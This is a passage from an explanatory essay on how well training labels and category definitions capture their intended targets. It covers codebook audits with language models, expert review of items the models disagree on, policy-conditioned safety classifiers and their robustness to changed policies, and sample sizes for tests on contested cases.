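A developer could reply that this standard is impossible to meet. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without intensive care, so every label will be a stand-in, and a stand-in may still be adequate for a stated purpose. Tal largely accepts this. Manufacturers calibrate kitchen scales against a metal weight rather than the official definition of the kilogram, which rests on physical constants. This works because the relationship between the weight and the definition is stable and well known.

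Health care cost is a poor measure of need because its relationship to illness differs between Black and White patients. A hospital could use recorded deaths to forecast deaths under its current practices, but not if it planned to change those practices in response to the forecast. The CDC's sepsis definition can be useful for tracking rates even if it misses some patients, as long as it misses a similar share each year, but a doctor deciding whether to treat one of those patients needs a different measure.

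Tal explains how accurate labels can mislead, but doesn't measure how often they do or how much harm results. In the pneumonia case, the researchers found the problem before it could harm anyone.

Tal recommends estimating how far the label departs from the target and taking that gap into account when reporting accuracy. Physicists do this with atomic clocks, whose official standard assumes an undisturbed atom that no laboratory can produce. They vary the conditions and calculate how the clock would behave under ideal ones. Doctors have less freedom to experiment, because finding out how patients with asthma fare under ordinary care would mean withholding treatment they need. A hospital may have to rely on doctors' knowledge instead, as Caruana's team did to learn why the asthma rule was misleading.

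## Trials of ways to specify a category

Changing the training label from cost to illness removed much of the bias in the care-programme algorithm. That worked because researchers could measure illness separately. Categories such as "riot" or "harmful" usually have no second measurement to switch to, so researchers have instead tried rewriting the definition, giving it to the classifier when it runs, and keeping different definitions separate.

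### Auditing a codebook

When a language model's label differs from the label in a dataset, the model may have misapplied a clear rule, the rule may be unclear, or the dataset may be wrong. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit to find out which:

1. Run the model on a sample of labelled texts. Pick out any category with clearly the lowest F1, and the one with the largest gap between precision and recall.
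2. Find out which other categories the model confuses it with.
3. Read five to ten of the affected texts. Decide whether the cause is the model, the codebook, the dataset's labels or a question that the definition leaves open.
4. Rewrite only the entries whose wording causes a recurring problem.
5. Compare the old and new codebooks on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

They tried this on the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, with Llama-3.3-70B as the labeller. The category OTHER had the lowest F1, and the model put 30% of its reports in ASSASSINATION. The two entries overlapped. OTHER covered violence from an unclear source, while ASSASSINATION covered bodies found with bullet wounds or marks of torture, so a report of an unidentified man found shot by a road fitted both. Tai and Li rewrote OTHER like this:

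| Part of the entry | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Incidents "not easily categorized", such as injuries from unexploded ordnance, or violence from an unclear source | The report has too little information about the attacker and target to choose a category, or the event falls outside all the others |
| Exclusion | None, except that the event must not fit another category | Don't use OTHER as a default when another category plausibly applies |
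| Boundary | None | A clash between groups is RIOT even if it isn't political. The deliberate killing of a particular person is ASSASSINATION. A body found with no sign of who was responsible or that the victim was singled out is OTHER. |

They also restricted ASSASSINATION to cases where the report shows that someone singled out the victim. On 1,045 new reports, F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for OTHER and from 0.725 to 0.771 for RIOT, although RIOT's entry had not changed. The average over all 12 categories hardly moved (0.731 to 0.734), so checking only the average would have missed these gains.

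The higher F1 shows that the model reproduces the original coders' labels better. As Tai and Li acknowledge, this doesn't make the new definition right. In the original entry, the sentence about bodies comes just after one about suspected government killings. Whoever wrote the entry may have wanted to count such victims even when a report couldn't show that anyone had targeted them, in which case the revision changed the category.

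The audit also found inconsistent labels that no rewriting could fix. The dataset labels some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts as attacks on civilians and other, almost identical reports as attacks on militants. Tai and Li did not change those entries.

Their other codebook sorts European leaders' statements after summits by who gets the credit or blame. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43, so part of the working definition was probably never written down. The audit found one contradiction in the codebook, a note that classed statements about what Europe "must" do as purely descriptive even if they gave someone credit. Correcting this raised the F1 for statements that share credit from 0.589 to 0.653.

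To see how much the model relied on category names, Tai and Li replaced them with codes such as L001 and left the definitions in place. With the original violence codebook, the F1 for OTHER fell from 0.404 to 0.235, so the name had been making up for a weak definition. With the revised codebook, it was 0.416 without the name. The F1 for RIOT instead rose, from 0.667 with its name to 0.804 without it. The word "riot" may have misled the model, or the model may have put fewer riots in OTHER once the name OTHER was gone.

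A codebook that suits one model may not suit another. The violence revisions also helped a second model, Gemma-4-31B. But when Tai and Li used Gemma's mistakes to write a new entry for shared credit, the entry raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029.

### Sending experts the disputed items

The audit needs labelled texts, which a new project may not have. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, look for weak definitions by comparing models with each other. They used a codebook with 29 categories of things that tutors do, such as types of explanation or feedback, and had six language models label 6,595 utterances with an early version. They scored the disagreement on each utterance as

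D = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

where p_c is the share of models that chose category c. D is 0 if all six agree, about 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they all differ.

Two experts then helped improve the codebook in three ways, and a language model wrote the new text each time. The researchers tested every version on 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled earlier.

| How the codebook was made | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
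|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Language model revises it alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer the model's questions about the categories | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label 60 disputed utterances each and explain why | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts revise it themselves over six months | About 300 for the whole project | 57.8% |

The explanations helped most where the models had disagreed most. For the ten most disputed categories, F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.568, compared with 0.429 for the experts' own revision. The models' outputs alone could be used to find a disputed boundary, but not to determine which side of it the experts wanted.

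The three hours of work did not replace the six months, because the experts did these tasks after finishing the original project and already knew the boundaries they were explaining. They had also labelled the test utterances themselves, and they did the labelling task last, after practice on the other two. A language model may also write instructions that suit other language models better than experts' instructions do. The study covers only one project, and no experts explained randomly chosen utterances for comparison, so the benefit of choosing disputed ones is unknown.

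Disagreement between models also can't reveal a mistake they all share. If all six took "protest" in its everyday sense, they would label supportive rallies the same way, and no expert would see those cases.

### Classifiers that take the definition as an input

With an ordinary classifier, a company that changes its definition of "harmful" has to relabel its data and retrain the model. Several developers now offer models that take the policy as part of the input, so the company can edit the policy instead. OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle categories, risks with too few examples to train on, and uses where explanations matter more than speed.

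OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model reached an F1 of 82.9% on a public moderation set from 2022. On an internal test that applied several policies at once, it judged every policy correctly for 46.3% of items. The second test is much stricter, because one mistake on any policy fails the item. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would pass 47% of items. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the model fails on unfamiliar policies.

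The comparison with the model it was built from is more informative. Training on policies raised the multi-policy score from 32.5% to 46.3%, but the score on the 2022 set rose only from 80.4% to 82.9%. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than one working from the policy text.

Nvidia's moderator accepts both text and images, and works in 12 languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.85 on two tests with custom policies, compared with 0.83 for the best competing model. The average was still 0.85 when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so the main benefit of the reasoning is that people can inspect it.

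Policy-aligned moderation (PAM), the method behind Fatehkia and colleagues' filter, uses the policy to create training data. Language models write requests and answers that comply with each rule or break it, and other models score the answers from 1 to 5. A small filter learns to predict those scores, with a separate output for each of 17 rules. It runs 5 to 100 times faster than models that process the whole policy for every item. But a company that changes a rule has to generate new examples and retrain the filter, and the filter learns the scoring models' interpretation of the rule, even if it is wrong.

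### Whether the classifiers follow a changed policy

A high score on policies close to common ideas of harm is weak evidence that a classifier follows the policy it is given. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that earlier work usually trained and tested classifiers under one fixed policy. A better test keeps the item the same and changes the policy so that the right answer changes.

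Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, deleted only the rule that an item broke, so the item complied with every remaining rule and its label should have become "safe". The small general model Qwen3-4B changed the label for 64% of items, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to enforce custom policies, did so for only 36%. Yet DynaGuard had the highest accuracy of the four models compared in a related test with the rules in their original order, at 81.7%, so a buyer who compared ordinary accuracy would have chosen the model that was worst at adjusting to a deleted rule. Its accuracy fell to 74.2% when the researchers shuffled the rules.

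*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found similar behaviour in tests on pictures. Several existing models gave the same verdict under both policies when one allowed a picture and the other forbade it. As a remedy, *SingGuard* (2026) describes training on the same content under different policies, with a new label for each policy. A model can't fit those labels by learning that certain content is always unsafe.

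Rewording a policy can also change a model's verdicts, even if the meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had language models judge records of what AI agents had done. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the models did use the policy. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the variation between identical runs. GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, showed no change beyond that variation.

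That study's dataset was unusually useful because people had labelled the same records under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differ for about 10% of records, and the researchers chose such records for half of their main sample. With both labels, a developer can check whether the verdicts that changed were the ones that should have.

Exceptions make policies harder to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations and policies of about 16 to 33 rules, and asked exactly which rules each conversation broke.

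| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | The same safeguard model, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Similar rules expressed in invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

In the last column, the researchers had already picked out the text relevant to each rule. The safeguard model then did much better when rules had exceptions, so its main difficulty there was combining the rules. This helped much less with invented concepts, where the model couldn't rely on the usual meanings of words.

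Exact matching exaggerates the failures, since one wrong rule out of 33 makes the whole answer count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also counted the wrong rules as a share of all rules that either the model or the answer key marked as broken. For GPT-5.5, that share was 10% with independent rules and 31% with invented concepts. Language models built the test and people reviewed samples, so some answers in the key may be doubtful. Real company policies will rarely be as strange as the invented ones, but the results suggest that companies should test a policy most carefully where its terms depart from ordinary usage.

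### Keeping the disagreement

A developer with labels from several sources can also train a model that doesn't force them into one definition. There are three main ways to do it:

| What the developer does | When it helps | What the user must then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model the source, or the source's definition, as an input | Every label has a known source | Whose definition to apply |
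| Trains on all labellers' answers instead of the majority's | The split in opinion is itself useful, for example for sending disputed items to a person | Whose opinions to count, and how large a share is enough to act |
| Trains one output for each definition | The user needs several definitions at once and has enough labels for each | Which output to use, or how to combine them |

Li and colleagues used a version of the first approach to combine safety datasets with different categories. They rewrote each dataset's categories as rules and attached some of those rules to every training example. A comment could then be unsafe under one dataset's rules and safe under another's without contradiction. Context Interchange did something similar for prices by recording what each source's prices meant. Using written definitions instead of source names also lets users supply a definition that no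 source has used. Their model averaged 84.5% accuracy, but that figure reflects the whole design, so it doesn't show how much attaching the rules helped.

Training on every rater's answer preserves information that a majority vote discards, which is useful for learning how people would react. It is less useful for enforcing a policy because, as with distributional preference learning, a split among raters doesn't show whether their definitions conflict or the item is just hard to judge. In the earlier hate-speech experiment, neither this method nor a separate output for each rater improved accuracy on boundary posts.

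Separate outputs can distinguish conflicting definitions from a doubtful item. If A's output is 0.98 and B's is 0.03, the definitions conflict, whereas two outputs near 0.7 suggest that the item is doubtful. The user can then apply one definition or have a person check every item on which the outputs differ. With PAM, the company chooses a weight and a cut-off for each rule.

Suppose one output estimates a 60% chance that a comment is rude and another estimates a 60% chance that it will make people leave. The chance of both is between 20% and 60%, depending on how often the two go together, and the chance of at least one is between 60% and 100%. A company whose definition requires both properties can multiply the two estimates only if the properties are independent. It would do better to label some comments under the combined definition and check its estimates against those labels.

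### How many contested cases a test needs

All these remedies need a test that includes the contested cases, labelled by someone who knows the intended definition. Collecting more votes is no substitute. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes a contest to find pictures that image classifiers might label wrongly. Even with up to 33 ratings each, 4,104 of the 10,668 pairs of picture and label had no clear answer, including just over half of the pairs for "bird". The researchers name the definition of the task as one of three sources of ambiguity. The person commissioning the model has to decide what the label is for before anyone can say whether a drawing of a bird counts.

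Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model follows the intended definition on 90% of contested cases or is effectively guessing, at 50%. Thirteen cases are enough if the developer passes a model that gets at least 10 right:

- A guessing model passes with probability (286 + 78 + 13 + 1)/2¹³, or 4.6%. The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 10, 11, 12 or 13 right.
- A model that is right 90% of the time fails with probability 3.4%.

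With 25 cases and a pass mark of 19, both risks fall below 1%.

These small samples are enough because 50% and 90% are far apart. A model that gets 10 of 13 cases right could plausibly have a true rate from about 46% to 95%. Telling 80% from 90% with similar risks of error takes roughly 130 cases. The cases should be a random selection of one kind of conflict. A model may handle sarcasm as intended but get quoted insults wrong, so a developer who cares about both needs 13 of each.

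A random test set is an inefficient way to measure how a model handles contested cases. If 10% of items are contested and the model is right on all the others, its overall accuracy is 95% when it guesses on the contested items and 99% when it gets 90% of them right. Distinguishing these two accuracies takes about 180 random items. Testing directly on contested cases requires less labelling under the intended definition, but the developer first has to find them by comparing the written definitions, having two sources label the same items, or collecting items on which models disagree.

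Tai and Li give a similar rule for checking whether a new codebook is better than an old one. Suppose the new version corrects a share p of n items and introduces no new errors. The improvement is p and its standard error is at most √(p/n), so the improvement is at least √(np) standard errors. A test with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power requires an improvement of about 2.8 standard errors, so n ≈ 8/p. The test therefore needs 100 items if the revision corrects 8% of a category's items, but only 16 on a set of contested cases where it corrects half.

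### Precise rules or judgment for "harmful" and "honest"

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with past decisions as guidance for moderating posts on the social network Bluesky. Two members of the research team labelled 4,000 posts, and a third settled their disagreements. Models given only short descriptions of the categories flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

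On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the rules and 0.59 with examples of earlier decisions. Only 27 of the posts were unsafe, so the two methods could still differ by a sizeable amount. Using examples took about three times as much time and money. Llama Guard, a model trained for safety classification, did worse than the general model it came from, even with the full policy supplied.

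The case for precise rules is that they make a label's meaning public and repeatable. Someone who disagrees can point to a sentence and propose another. If each rater instead decides what "harmful" means, the reward model learns a mixture of their definitions. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) objects that the general principles built into chatbots are typically vague and outside the control of the organisations that use them.

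The argument for relying on judgment is that no list of rules anticipates every case, and applying the rules takes judgment anyway. Majumdar and colleagues looked at posts that one model called rude and another called safe. The first model tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it, so a rule supported each label. Longer policies bring more such conflicts, and Meta's runs to about 26,000 words. A precise rule can also be wrong. A ban on all instructions for picking locks is easy to enforce, but it stops a chatbot from helping people locked out of their own homes.

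The word "honest" is ambiguous even before anyone writes a rule for applying it. Suppose a chatbot confidently gives a wrong date that was common in its training data. The answer is dishonest if "dishonest" means "untrue", but not if it means "intended to deceive". A rater can look up the date but can't see whether the model had contrary information, which is hidden context. Labels for "honest" will therefore tend to measure accuracy, or how accurate an answer sounds. A rule that every claim must match a reliable source would make those labels more consistent, but it wouldn't make them better at identifying intent to deceive.

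A developer could split the word into parts that raters can judge separately, such as whether a statement is true, whether it leaves a false impression and whether it admits uncertainty. Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as a true but misleading answer, a lie told by a character in a story, or a refusal to reveal a confidential price. In the approach of He, Zhou and colleagues, the people responsible decide a set of these difficult cases and explain their reasons, which become entries in the codebook. Some of the decided cases have to be kept for testing and left out of the codebook and the training data, because a model tested on examples it was given could pass by copying them.
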